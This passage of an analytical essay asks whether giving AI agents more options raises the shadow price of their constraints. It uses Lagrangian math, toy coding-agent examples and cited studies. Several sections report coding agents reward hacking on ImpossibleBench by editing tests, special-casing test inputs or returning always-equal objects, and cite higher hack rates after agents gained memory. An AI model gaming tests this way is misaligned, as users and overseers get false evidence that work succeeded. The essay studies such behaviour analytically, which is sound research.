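# Does giving an AI agent more options raise the shadow price of its constraints?

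## What a shadow price is and why more options might raise it

The shadow price of a limit is the extra performance gained by loosening it slightly, per unit of loosening. The idea comes from economics and mathematical optimisation. For a factory under an emissions cap, the shadow price is the extra profit it could make if it were allowed to emit one more tonne. An AI agent that must do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured harm below a fixed ceiling also has a shadow price for that ceiling. In many cases this price rises as the agent becomes more capable, since a more capable agent can find ways to gain more by breaking the rule, but it does not always rise.

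A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits software through tools. A user might ask one to fix a bug but forbid it to edit the tests, the small programs that check whether the fix works. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in such tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model they ran, still passed 54% of one set of realistic repair tasks under their strictest instructions. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or that returned objects which counted as equal to anything.

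In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents something new, a persistent memory, and left the rule as it was. The agents wrote themselves notes while repairing tests that really were out of date, then carried the notes into ImpossibleBench. The hack rate, the share of runs in which an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, rose from 29% to 74% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and hardly changed for Claude Fable 5.

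However, a hack rate measures what an agent did, not what it would gain from a slightly looser rule, which is the shadow price. A note about updating failing tests may change an agent's habits without giving it new abilities (Opus 4.8 could edit tests before it had any notes). The question here is whether getting new tools under the same rule increases what the agent would gain from loosening that rule slightly.

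### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The agent's option set contains all the actions or plans it is able to carry out, permitted or not. Write r(x) for the performance of option x and h(x) for its measured harm. The harm limit b is the fixed ceiling. An option with h(x) ≤ b is a within-limit option, and one with h(x) > b is an over-limit option. The agent's problem is to

maximise r(x) over the option set, subject to h(x) ≤ b,

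and the value function V(b) is the best performance it can reach that way. V never falls as b grows, because a looser limit takes no option away.

Researchers train real systems on constrained problems like this. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses the constrained Markov decision process, the standard version for agents that learn by trial and error. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets up the same problem for a language model's answers, with helpfulness as the performance and a harmlessness budget as the limit. Both apply the limit to average harm, so a policy may be a lottery that picks among options at random.

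The usual way to solve these problems is to replace the ceiling with a charge. The Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = r(x) − λ(h(x) − b),

where λ, the multiplier, is a charge of zero or more on each unit of harm. If performance is concave in the choice, harm is convex, and some option lies strictly inside the limit, then there is a charge at which the agent's best choice under the ceiling is also its best choice with no ceiling and the charge in place.

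At the optimum, the multiplier and the limit satisfy complementary slackness: λ(h(x) − b) = 0. The multiplier is therefore zero unless harm is exactly at the limit. An agent whose best plan already does less harm than the limit allows would gain nothing from a looser one. The multiplier can also be zero when harm is at the limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives an example in which the limit falls exactly on the choice the agent would have made without it.

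λ is a shadow price because it equals the slope of V. Suppose x is a single number, r and h are smooth, and the limit binds. Let x(b) be the best choice under limit b, so V(b) = r(x(b)).

1. By the chain rule, V′(b) = r′(x(b)) · x′(b).
2. At the optimum the Lagrangian is flat in x, so r′(x(b)) = λ h′(x(b)).
3. The best choice stays at the limit as the limit moves, so h(x(b)) = b. Differentiating both sides gives h′(x(b)) · x′(b) = 1.

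Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives V′(b) = λ h′(x(b)) · x′(b) = λ. The tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives this argument for two variables. Lee applies it to minimisation, which flips the sign.

The envelope theorem is a faster way to derive this. It gives the slope of the best achievable value without tracking how the best choice of x moves, because a small change in x from its optimum doesn't change the Lagrangian L to first order. We can therefore hold x fixed and differentiate L with respect to b. Since b appears only in the term λb, the slope is λ.

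This example inverts one of Lee's. Suppose a coding agent merges x hundred changes without review. The harm is h(x) = x, and performance is r(x) = 4x − x². With no limit, the agent would choose x = 2 and score 4. Under a limit of b = 1, it chooses x = 1 and scores 3. The condition r′ = λh′ then gives λ = 4 − 2 = 2. The best score under a limit b is V(b) = 4b − b² for any b up to 2, and its slope at b = 1 is also 2. Allowing one more unreviewed change raises b to 1.01 and V from 3 to 3.0199, a rise of 0.0199 compared with the predicted 0.02.

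A shadow price is also the most an agent would give up, per unit, to exceed a limit slightly. In an example from *Optimization with an equality constraint*, the law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, and an inspector offers to overlook a small excess ε of one of them in exchange for a bribe. The most the firm will pay is about ελ, where λ is the multiplier, or shadow price. With the tutorial's numbers, this is ε/3. A shadow price is measured in units of performance per unit of whatever the limit restricts, such as harm. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains question-answering agents under several budgets, including one on the amount of text they can pass to a language model. The multiplier for that budget is measured in extra accuracy per extra token. Training raises the multiplier when average use is over budget and lowers it when average use is under budget,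 but never below zero.

### Why it seems that the price must rise

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the best-known case that capability and prohibitions conflict. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping carry out the rubbish. The programmers add computing power, and the AI can now conceive of giving people heroin as an option, so they penalise that. The AI gets a little smarter and turns to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it starts to think about inventing a new one. The article predicts this pattern whenever an agent searches for plans by their consequences, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one, and nobody has specified exactly what is of value.

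This suggests that the shadow price rises with capability. Each increase in capability adds options, and some of the best new ones are options that people would forbid, so the agent gives up more by following the rule. Some of the evidence fits this argument. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although the newer Claude models in their sample cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

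The drug story is an awkward fit for a shadow price, though. When the AI moves from heroin to cocaine, cocaine is not yet on the penalised list, so its measured harm is zero and it counts as within the limit. The programmers are right to be alarmed, because their measure misses real harm. But an AI that has found a good unpenalised substitute gains very little from permission to use heroin again, so the shadow price of the heroin ban has, if anything, fallen.

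New abilities usually help with what the rule allows as well as what it forbids. When Zhong and colleagues let agents see which tests had failed and resubmit, the average pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found something similar with training. Models trained on a task involving a limited resource did more verified work whether or not their authority to use it was restricted, but when it was restricted, profitable violations also rose sharply. Some of the extra work in the restricted setting came from those violations, so the experiment does not cleanly separate gains in permitted work from gains in forbidden work. Still, a better agent tends to be better at several things at once, and the intuition covers only some of them.

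### Three claims that come apart

The case for a rising price runs together three different statements about what happens when the option set grows:

- The best over-limit option improves.
- The total cost of the constraint rises, this being the best performance with no limit minus V(b).
- The shadow price rises, this being the slope of V at b.

The agent that merges unreviewed changes could receive either of two upgrades. Each adds a new way of working and keeps the old one available. The new way's column heading gives its performance at harm x.

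| At harm limit b = 1 | Before: 4x − x² | Upgrade A: 3 + 2x − x²/4 | Upgrade B: 9x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance within the limit, V(1) | 3 | 4.75 | 6 |
| Performance of the best over-limit option | 4 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Total cost of the constraint | 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Shadow price | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Both upgrades make the best forbidden plan much better. Upgrade A also more than doubles the total cost of the constraint, but the shadow price falls because the profit beyond the limit is spread out to x = 4, and the first small step past the limit earns less than before. Upgrade B leaves less total profit to gain beyond the limit but concentrates it just past b, so the total cost falls while the shadow price rises.

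In a smooth problem like this one, the total cost is the sum of the shadow price over every limit from b to the point where the limit stops mattering. It therefore depends on all of V past b, while the shadow price depends only on V right next to b.

Much of the discussion of what is lost to safety concerns total losses, which could move in the opposite direction from the value of slightly relaxing a constraint. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is related to the total loss from the constraint, but it also includes any accidental damage from the training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a closer measure, the loss at a fixed safety target. He also collects earlier results in which the tax shrank as models grew. Training on human feedback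 reduced capability in models below about 10 billion parameters but increased it in models with 13 and 52 billion. The forum post *Safety tax functions* considers the total investment needed to keep a technology safe at each level of capability, and describes curves that level off, rise indefinitely, or peak and then fall.

### What a larger option set guarantees

If an agent gains options and loses none, every old option that met the limit still meets it, so V is at least as high as before at every b. Nothing else follows from the added options alone, including whether V's slope rises or falls, because a higher curve can be steeper or flatter than a lower one at any given point.

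Let G(b) be the amount by which the new V exceeds the old one. G is never negative, and its slope at b is the change in the shadow price. The shadow price rises if the new options would help more under a slightly looser limit, and falls if they would help less. At b = 1, upgrade A adds 1.75 to performance, but that gain shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per unit of harm allowed, so the shadow price falls by 0.5. Upgrade B adds 3, and its gain grows at a rate of 1 per unit, so the shadow price rises by 1.

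Giving the coding agent better tools does not always raise the shadow price of the rule against editing tests. Suppose honest work passes the tests in 60% of runs and editing the tests always passes. Let b be the share of runs in which the agent may edit them, and suppose it picks those runs at random before it starts. Its best pass rate is V(b) = 0.6 + 0.4b, so the shadow price is 0.4. If a debugger lifts honest work to 80%, V(b) becomes 0.8 + 0.2b and the shadow price halves to 0.2, even though the agent can still cheat in all the same ways. A tool that helps only with cheating raises the shadow price. If editing had at first worked in 80% of runs, against 60% for honest work, a tool that made it always work would have doubled the shadow price from 0.2 to 0.4.

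An agent that could tell in advance which runs it would fail would use its allowance only on those. For a small enough b, its shadow price would then be 1 with or without the debugger.

To decide a particular case, we first have to keep the units and the limit the same before and after, and check that V has a slope at b, since with few options it may have a kink there. We then consider the effect of adding a single option, followed by the effects of broader kinds of capability gain, such as doing everything better or doing the same work with less harm. Theory can usually narrow the answer but not settle it. Economists have faced the same question about firms that improve their technology under a pollution limit, and we can try to measure the change in an AI agent. Whether a higher price makes the agent more likely to break the rule is a separate question, which the arguments of Nate Soares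 and Joe Carlsmith, two writers on AI risk, help address.

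## What to hold fixed before comparing two shadow prices

An upgrade rarely changes only the agent's options. Testers may also score the new agent on a different scale or give it a different limit, and either change can move the shadow price even if the agent gains no options. Some problems have no single shadow price to compare because the value function V has a corner or a jump at the limit b.

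### The scale of performance

Multiplying every reward by k leaves the agent's choices unchanged but makes V k times as large at every limit, so its slope, the shadow price, is also k times as large. A tester who switches from scoring in fractions to percentages therefore multiplies the price by 100. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their usual size. The multipliers differed roughly in proportion to the rewards, though the largest had not finished rising.

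A less obvious version of this mistake is to divide each agent's score by its own best unconstrained score, so that every agent has a maximum of 1. The shadow prices are comparable only if both scores are divided by the same number. For the agent that merges unreviewed changes, upgrade B raised the shadow price from 2 to 3 and the best unconstrained score from 4 to 6.75. After the division, the shadow price goes from 2/4 = 0.5 to 3/6.75 ≈ 0.44, so the upgrade appears to lower it.

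Some training code also rescales the multiplier automatically. Stooke and colleagues multiply the harm term in each update by the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the harm gradient, so that training behaves the same way at any reward scale. (A gradient measures how strongly reward or harm responds to small changes in the agent.) At the optimum r′ = λh′, so this ratio equals the shadow price and the algorithm learns a multiplier of 1. Training logs from before and after an upgrade could therefore both show a value near 1 even if the price had changed. Multiplying the logged value by the ratio recovers the price.

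Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated robot tasks and plotted return against harm. The curves were generally steeper in the four tasks with speed limits than in the four navigation tasks. They attribute this to differences of scale but still conclude that the limits in the speed tasks are more restrictive, which doesn't follow. In Goal, a navigation task, average return rose from 5.8 to 23.8 as average harm rose from 8.5 to 25.5, or about 1.1 per unit of harm. In Hopper, a speed-limit task, it rose from 1,292 to 1,980 as harm rose from 6 to 429, or about 1.6 per unit. As a share of the higher return, though, that is about 4.5% per unit of harm in Goal and 0.08% in Hopper. The Hopper averages are noisy, but not enough to explain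 a gap this large. Two different tasks have no common scale, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same task.

### The measure of harm

The units of harm also affect the shadow price, but in the opposite direction. Counting damage in cents instead of dollars divides the price by 100. A harder problem arises when an action's harm changes but the units stay the same.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's risk as the share of runs in which it breaks a rule, times the average severity of the breaches. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Two agents that each break a rule in 10% of runs would therefore have expected harms of 0.025 and 0.1 if one's breaches were all low severity and the other's were all high. A limit on the breach rate alone would not distinguish between them.

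Suppose the coding agent's honest work passes the tests in 60% of runs, its edited tests always pass, and each edit has low severity (0.25). If expected harm may not exceed 0.05, the agent can edit tests in 20% of runs. It then passes 68% of the time, and its shadow price is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. Now suppose a stronger agent works on more important software, where the same edit has medium severity (0.5). The same limit allows edits in only 10% of runs, so the pass rate drops to 64%. The shadow price halves to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, even though editing the tests still raises a run's chance of passing by 40 percentage points.

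The agent in this example has gained no options. Each edit now uses twice as much of the allowance, so the same b limits the agent more tightly. The fall in V shows this, since added options can never lower V. But if the upgrade had also improved honest work, V might have risen anyway. A safer check is to sample the old agent's actions and score the harm they would do if the new agent took them.

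The measure can also misstate the harm from the new options. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, whether the waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. If the system discovers a reaction that produces less waste, but most of it toxic, the real harm rises even though the measured harm falls. The shadow price would then be correct for kilograms of waste but would be no guide to the shadow price of poisoning people.

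### A limit that moves

A limit can be a fixed number or depend on what the agent would otherwise do. For example, a pollution quota set per unit of output grows as a firm produces more.

Suppose the agent that merges unreviewed changes is allowed to merge only half as many as it would with no limit. Before the upgrade, it would merge 2 hundred without a limit, so the limit is 1 and the price is 2. The upgrade gives it a new way of working with performance 1 + 3.5x − x²/2. It would now merge 3.5 hundred without a limit, so its limit rises to 1.75, and the price there is 3.5 − 1.75 = 1.75. At the old limit, the price would have been 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. The new options raised the price from 2 to 2.5, and the looser limit then lowered it to 1.75. A tester who missed the change in the limit would report that the upgrade had lowered the price.

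An upgrade can also change the baseline from which testers measure harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss penalties for how far the world departs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but for an agent driving on a motorway it probably means a crash, so that agent is penalized for preventing one. An upgrade that lets an assistant drive therefore changes both its options and its baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision, so a new baseline can change the measured harm of the same decision.

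Even a limit stated as a plain number has to be the same in both tests. In one of the navigation tasks that Spoor and colleagues studied, the curve is steep up to a harm of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. Moving the limit from 10 to 100 would therefore make the shadow price fall sharply, even if the agent stayed the same.

### Corners

Suppose the agent gains 3 points from its first hundred unreviewed merges, which are urgent fixes, and 1 point from each further hundred, which are routine. V then has a corner at b = 1. Under any penalty between 1 and 3 points per hundred, the agent merges all the urgent fixes and none of the routine ones, which puts it exactly at the limit, so every number from 1 to 3 is a valid multiplier. Loosening the limit slightly gains 1 point per unit, the smallest multiplier, and tightening it slightly loses 3 points per unit, the largest.

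In *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) prove this rule for insurers who divide catastrophe losses under capacity limits and similar restrictions. The lowest total risk the insurers can achieve is piecewise linear in those limits, and its slope may change where the set of binding limits changes. In *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, Gao (2019) shows for a broader class of problems that any valid multiplier is an upper bound on the gain from loosening a constraint, and recommends using the smallest one.

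This matters because optimisation software may return any valid multiplier. Suppose an upgrade makes routine merges worth 2 instead of 1. The gain from loosening doubles, but the software might return 2.8 before the upgrade and 2.2 after it, so the price would seem to fall. The comparison should use the gain from loosening both before and after the upgrade, because the question is what an agent would gain from a looser limit.

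V can also have an upward-bending corner at b, for instance where a new way of working overtakes the old one. The gain from loosening the limit is larger there than the loss from tightening it, so no charge on harm will hold the agent at the limit. It would always do better with a little more harm or a little less. Choosing between the two ways of working at random removes the corner, if the rules allow it.

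### Limits on each act

Suppose a coding agent has three options. Honest work does no harm and scores 60, skipping the slow tests does 2 units of harm and scores 70, and editing the tests does 5 units and scores 100. If the limit b applies to average harm, the agent can mix honest work with editing the tests. The best average score V rises in a straight line from 60 at b = 0 to 100 at b = 5, so the shadow price at b = 3 is 8 points per unit of harm.

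If the limit applies to each act, a lottery doesn't help, because the agent may never choose an option with harm above b. V is then a step function that stays at 60 until b reaches 2, jumps to 70, stays there until b reaches 5, and jumps to 100. Its slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. At b = 3 the slope is zero, even though raising the limit to 5 would let the agent score 30 more. If an upgrade raised the score for editing to 130, that slope would still be zero, but the gain from raising the limit to 5 would double to 60.

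For a staircase, we have to replace the multiplier with a finite difference, (V(b + Δ) − V(b))/Δ, and use the same Δ before and after. The result depends heavily on Δ. Starting from b = 3 on the original staircase, a Δ of 1 gives 0, a Δ of 2 gives 15 and a Δ of 4 gives 7.5.

Researchers who study problems with whole-number choices have proposed ways to settle on one figure. Kim and Cho (1988), in *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision*, use the average shadow price, which is the largest gain per unit over every possible size of loosening. Here it is 15. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2003), in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price*, consider limits that can move only in discrete steps, and price the next step. With steps of 1, that price is 0. They show that the two figures agree if returns diminish. Here they don't, since the first extra unit of allowance gains nothing and the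 second gains 30. When most of the possible gain comes from one large forbidden act, the average shadow price will reflect that gain, but the price of the next step may not.

### Absolute bans

A rule that an agent must never edit the tests sets the limit b to 0. Measured harm can't go below zero, so the limit can't be tightened, and the only price left is the gain from the first bit of harm. Bernard and colleagues' result for tightening likewise requires a tighter limit that the insurers could still meet. When the insurers' combined capacity only just covers the largest possible loss, the multipliers can all rise by the same amount, however large, and remain valid. The multiplier on a ban has no upper bound either, because any charge above the price of the first bit of harm also keeps the agent at zero.

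This makes the multiplier from training especially misleading. Training lowers a multiplier only when average harm is below b. Average harm can't be below zero, so at b = 0 the multiplier can rise but never fall. An agent that often broke the rule while learning would end up with a higher multiplier than one that rarely did, even if both had the same V.

The true price can mislead as well, because it may be huge when the total gain is tiny. Suppose that without any forbidden act an agent scores 60, and compare two bans:

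| Forbidden act | V(b) at first | Harm at which the gain stops | Price at b = 0 | Total cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden log file | 60 + 1,000b | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Editing the tests | 60 + 4b | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The first ban's shadow price is 250 times the second's, but the agent would gain 400 times as much from lifting the second ban as from lifting the first. This is because the first ban's shadow price of 1,000 applies only to the first ten-thousandth of a unit of harm.

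The shadow price of a ban can be infinite. If V(b) = 60 + 0.1√b for b up to 1, the agent can gain at most 0.1 from a looser limit, but the slope of V at zero is infinite. No finite charge would then reduce the harm to zero. At a charge of 5 per unit, the agent would still do 0.0001 units. The usual guarantee that a suitable charge exists requires an option strictly inside the limit, and a ban leaves none. For bans, it is better to compare the gain from a small allowance of stated size, such as one edited test per thousand runs, and to report it alongside the total value lost to the ban.

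### Agents that share a limit

Caputo (2007), in *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, considers two firms that sell competing products under a single cap on their combined emissions. Each firm chooses its output and its spending on pollution control to maximise its own profit, given what the other does. A firm's multiplier is the profit it would gain from a slightly higher cap if the other firm changed nothing. But the other firm will usually respond. It may emit more, which uses up some of the new allowance, or sell more, which reduces the first firm's revenue. The shadow value is the multiplier plus the effect of this response on the first firm's profit.

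The envelope theorem lets us ignore small changes in a firm's own choices, but not in its rival's. The rival chose its output to maximise its own profit, so a small change in that output can raise or lower the first firm's profit to first order.

Suppose two copies of the agent that merges unreviewed changes share a limit of 2, measured in hundreds of changes, and split any allowance evenly. Each merges 1 and has a multiplier of 2. If the limit rises by 0.01, each agent gets half of the increase, so it gains about 0.01 instead of the 0.02 it would gain from the whole increase. The shadow value to each agent is therefore 1, which is the multiplier of 2 plus a response effect of −1. If an upgrade then makes the second agent faster, so that it takes 90% of any further allowance, the first agent's multiplier is still 2, but the value to it of a looser limit falls to 0.2.

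If one operator directs both agents to maximise their total score, the problem has a single decision-maker, and the multiplier on the shared limit is again the shadow price for the pair. When the agents choose separately, we have to loosen the shared limit, let both adjust, and measure how much each one gains.

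## How one added option changes the shadow price

Let D(b) be the new V minus the old V at the limit b (the gain G(b) from the first section). As long as the agent loses no options, D is never negative. The slope of D is the new shadow price minus the old one, so the price rises exactly where D increases with b and falls where D decreases.

Economists call the new options complements to the harm allowance if a looser limit makes them worth more, and substitutes if it makes them worth less. An upgrade that adds 100 points at every limit doesn't change the shadow price.

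An upgrade usually can't change the price without also improving what the agent achieves within the limit. If the new options add nothing at the current limit, then D(b) = 0. D is never negative, so this is its minimum, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so the price stays the same. The exceptions are corners and absolute bans. When routine merges became more valuable just past a corner, the gain from loosening doubled although V(b) didn't change. Under a ban, a new forbidden act can also raise the price without changing V(b).

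Health economists have considered the same question with money in place of harm. The shadow price of a health service's fixed budget is the extra health that a little more money would buy. They usually quote the inverse, called the cost-effectiveness threshold, so a higher threshold means a lower shadow price. Simoens (2010), in *Health Economic Assessment*, argues that switching to generic medicines buys more health from the same budget and that the threshold will therefore fall. This assumes that a higher V must also be steeper. Paulden, O'Mahony and McCabe (2017), in *Determinants of Change in the Cost-effectiveness Threshold*, conclude that more efficient treatments and new technologies can move the threshold either way. The direction depends partly on whether the affected treatment is the marginal one, meaning the last one the budget covers.

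Suppose a health service has $10 million to spend and measures health in QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1). Treating everyone with medicine A costs $8 million and yields 800 QALYs. Medicine B costs $4 million and yields 200, and medicine C costs $5 million and yields 100. The service buys all of A and half of B, and another million would buy 50 more QALYs, which is the shadow price of the budget. If a generic halves the cost of A, the service can buy all of A and B and some of C. Total health rises from 900 to 1,040 QALYs, but the shadow price falls to 20 QALYs per million. If the generic had instead cut the cost of B to $3 million, the shadow price would have risen to about 67.

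### Options as points on a graph

For a single new option, a simpler test works without D. It assumes there is only one limit, on expected harm, so the agent can use lotteries.

We can plot each option as a point, with harm on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. A lottery between two options lies on the straight line joining their points, since its expected harm and expected performance are averages of theirs. A string stretched over the top of all the points traces the best expected performance a lottery can achieve at each level of expected harm. V follows the string up to its highest point and is flat from there on, because the agent doesn't have to use its whole allowance. V is therefore concave, meaning it never gets steeper as b grows.

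Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same is true of an agent that takes many actions in sequence. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. Total reward and total harm are both sums over these frequencies, so the third policy's reward and harm are also the averages of theirs. They also show that the result still approximately holds when the policy has to be a neural network, provided the network is flexible enough to come close to any policy.

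*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent may need to randomise its choices, but only if it has a constraint. With one constraint, randomising between two fixed policies is enough. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves this for a system that tracks several changing sources with a limit on how often it transmits. In a computed example from *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the transmission budget falls between the amounts two fixed policies would use, so the best policy has to randomise between them.

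Machine-learning researchers use the same graph to compare classifiers, such as programs that flag fraudulent accounts. Harm is the share of honest accounts a program flags, and performance is the share of fraudulent accounts it catches. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett draw the string over the top of the points and note that each new classifier either pushes it outwards or can be ignored.

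### The rule and its proof

Let the new option have harm p and performance q. If q is no higher than the old V at p, the agent could already do as well with a lottery, so nothing changes. If q is higher:

- When p is above b, the shadow price rises or stays the same.
- When p is below b, the shadow price falls or stays the same.
- When p equals b, V gets a corner at b.

The proof uses two straight lines from the new point that touch the old V without crossing it. One touches it to the left of the new point, at harm l, and the other to the right, at harm r. The new V follows the old curve up to l, the left line from l to p, the right line from p to r, and the old curve again after r.

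For a limit between l and p, the new price is the slope of the left line. The old V touches that line at l and lies below it afterwards. Since the old V is concave, it can't be steeper than the line anywhere to the right of l, or it would have risen above the line. The new price is therefore at least as high as the old one.

For limits between p and r, the new price is no higher than the old one. The old V is below the right line at p and reaches it by r. Since the old V gets no steeper between p and r, it must be at least as steep as the line throughout, or it would cross the line at r. For limits below l or above r, V is unchanged, and so is the price.

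Some new options allow only one of the two lines. If the new option outperforms all the old ones, there is no line to the right. V is flat beyond p, so the price there is zero, which is no higher than before. If the new option does less harm than any old one, there is no line to the left, and only the argument for limits above p applies.

D therefore rises from zero at l to a peak at p, the harm of the new option, and then falls. When the agent's limit is below p, D is rising, because a slightly higher limit would let the agent use the new option more often. When the limit is above p, the agent can already use the new option as often as it likes. It would use any further allowance to move to something more harmful, which is a smaller improvement now that the new option is available, so D falls.

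The intuition that capability raises the shadow price is correct for any single new option whose harm is above the limit. The debugger, which halved the shadow price of the rule against editing tests, was a new option whose harm was below the limit.

A quick calculation shows whether a new option will change the shadow price. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) treats the choice of a lottery as a linear programme. The agent maximises expected performance by choosing probabilities that add up to 1 and keep expected harm within the limit. The paper's test for whether another option belongs in the lottery is to score it by subtracting its harm, multiplied by the current price λ, from its performance. Every option in the best lottery has the same score, V(b) − λb. If V has no corner at b and the new option's score, q − λp, is higher, the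 option improves V(b). The price then changes too, unless it was already zero and p is below b. Comparing p with b shows whether the price rises or falls.

A good option well below the limit also caps the shadow price. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that if performance runs from 0 to 1 and some option's harm is at least δ below the limit, there is a valid multiplier no larger than 1/δ. The proof also gives a tighter cap, (V(b) − that option's performance)/δ. For example, if an agent gains an option that scores 0.9 with harm 0.5 below the limit, the price can't exceed (1 − 0.9)/0.5 = 0.2, because V(b) is at most 1. This cap holds whatever over-limit options the agent gains later.

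### Four sets of options

Suppose a coding agent works in one of two modes each week. In careful mode it ships 4 features and no bugs, and in fast mode it ships 12 features and 4 bugs. As (harm, performance) points, these are (0, 4) and (4, 12). If the limit is an average of b = 2 bugs a week, the agent does best by using each mode half the time, which averages 8 features a week. For any limit b from 0 to 4, the highest average it can reach is V(b) = 4 + 2b, so the shadow price is 2 features per bug.

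The agent could gain either of two new modes. Screened mode uses an automatic checker and ships 9 features with 1 bug, so its point is (1, 9). Parallel mode runs several copies of the agent at once and ships 13 features with 3 bugs, so its point is (3, 13).

| Modes available | Best lottery at b = 2 | V(2) | Shadow price | Best with no limit | Total cost of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
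| Careful, fast | 1/2 careful, 1/2 fast | 8 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| With screened added | 2/3 screened, 1/3 fast | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| With parallel added | 1/3 careful, 2/3 parallel | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| With both added | 1/2 screened, 1/2 parallel | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

At the old shadow price of 2 features per bug, careful and fast mode both score 4 after the deduction for bugs. Screened mode scores 9 − 2 = 7 and parallel mode scores 13 − 6 = 7, so each is worth adding and beats the old modes by 3. Adding either one raises V(2) from 8 to 10, but screened mode lowers the shadow price to 1, while parallel mode raises it to 3.

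The price is the slope of the line between the two modes that the agent mixes. With screened mode available, the agent uses extra allowance to switch some weeks from screened to fast, which gains 3 features for 3 more bugs. With parallel mode available, it switches weeks from careful to parallel, which gains 9 features for 3 more bugs. For screened mode, the gain D is 3b up to b = 1 and 4 − b from there to b = 4, so at b = 2 it falls by 1 per additional bug allowed. For parallel mode, D is b up to b = 3, so at b = 2 it rises by 1 per additional bug allowed.

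With both modes added, the price is 2 again because their effects cancel. Someone who tracked only the price would therefore miss an upgrade that added 3 features a week. The rule still holds at each step. Adding parallel mode to an agent that already has screened mode raises the price from 1 to 2, and adding screened mode to an agent that already has parallel mode lowers it from 3 to 2.

If the limit had been 1 bug a week, screened mode would have exactly met it. The old price was 2 on both sides of that limit. With screened mode, the agent gains 1 feature per bug from a looser limit and loses 5 per bug from a tighter one. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) calls these the buying price and the selling price. A new option that improves V exactly at b lowers the buying price, unless that price was already zero. It also raises the selling price whenever the limit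 can be tightened. This case can arise in practice, since a developer may tune a new tool until it only just meets the limit.

### What happens to the total cost

Adding parallel mode raises the shadow price from 2 to 3 features per bug, but lowers the total number of features the agent loses to the limit from 4 to 3. Without parallel mode, raising the limit would gain the agent 2 features for each extra bug allowed, up to 2 extra bugs. With parallel mode, allowing 1 extra bug would gain it 3 features, and raising the limit further would gain nothing, because parallel mode is the agent's best option and the limit stops mattering at b = 3.

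The change in the total cost equals the increase in the best performance with no limit, minus D(b). For parallel mode, this is 1 − 2 = −1. A new within-limit option cannot raise the total cost, because D is at or past its peak at b, so the option adds at least as much at b as it would with no limit. An over-limit option can raise or lower the total cost. If parallel mode shipped 16 features, the total cost would be 4, the same as before the upgrade, and if it shipped 19, the total cost would be 5.

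The results change if the limit of 2 bugs applies to every week, because the agent then may not use lotteries. This rules out fast and parallel mode entirely, so the agent's best option is screened mode if it has it, and careful mode otherwise.

| Modes available | V(2) without lotteries | Total cost without lotteries | Total cost with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fast | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| With screened added | 9 | 3 | 2 |
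| With parallel added | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| With both added | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Parallel mode now raises the number of features lost to the limit by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, because it still adds 1 feature to what the agent could do with no limit but nothing to what it can do within the limit. With lotteries, the agent could run parallel mode in two weeks out of three and make up for the bugs in the third. Without lotteries, an option that exceeds the limit can never reduce the loss. The slope of V at b = 2 is zero in all four cases, since V is a step function.

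### When there is more than one limit

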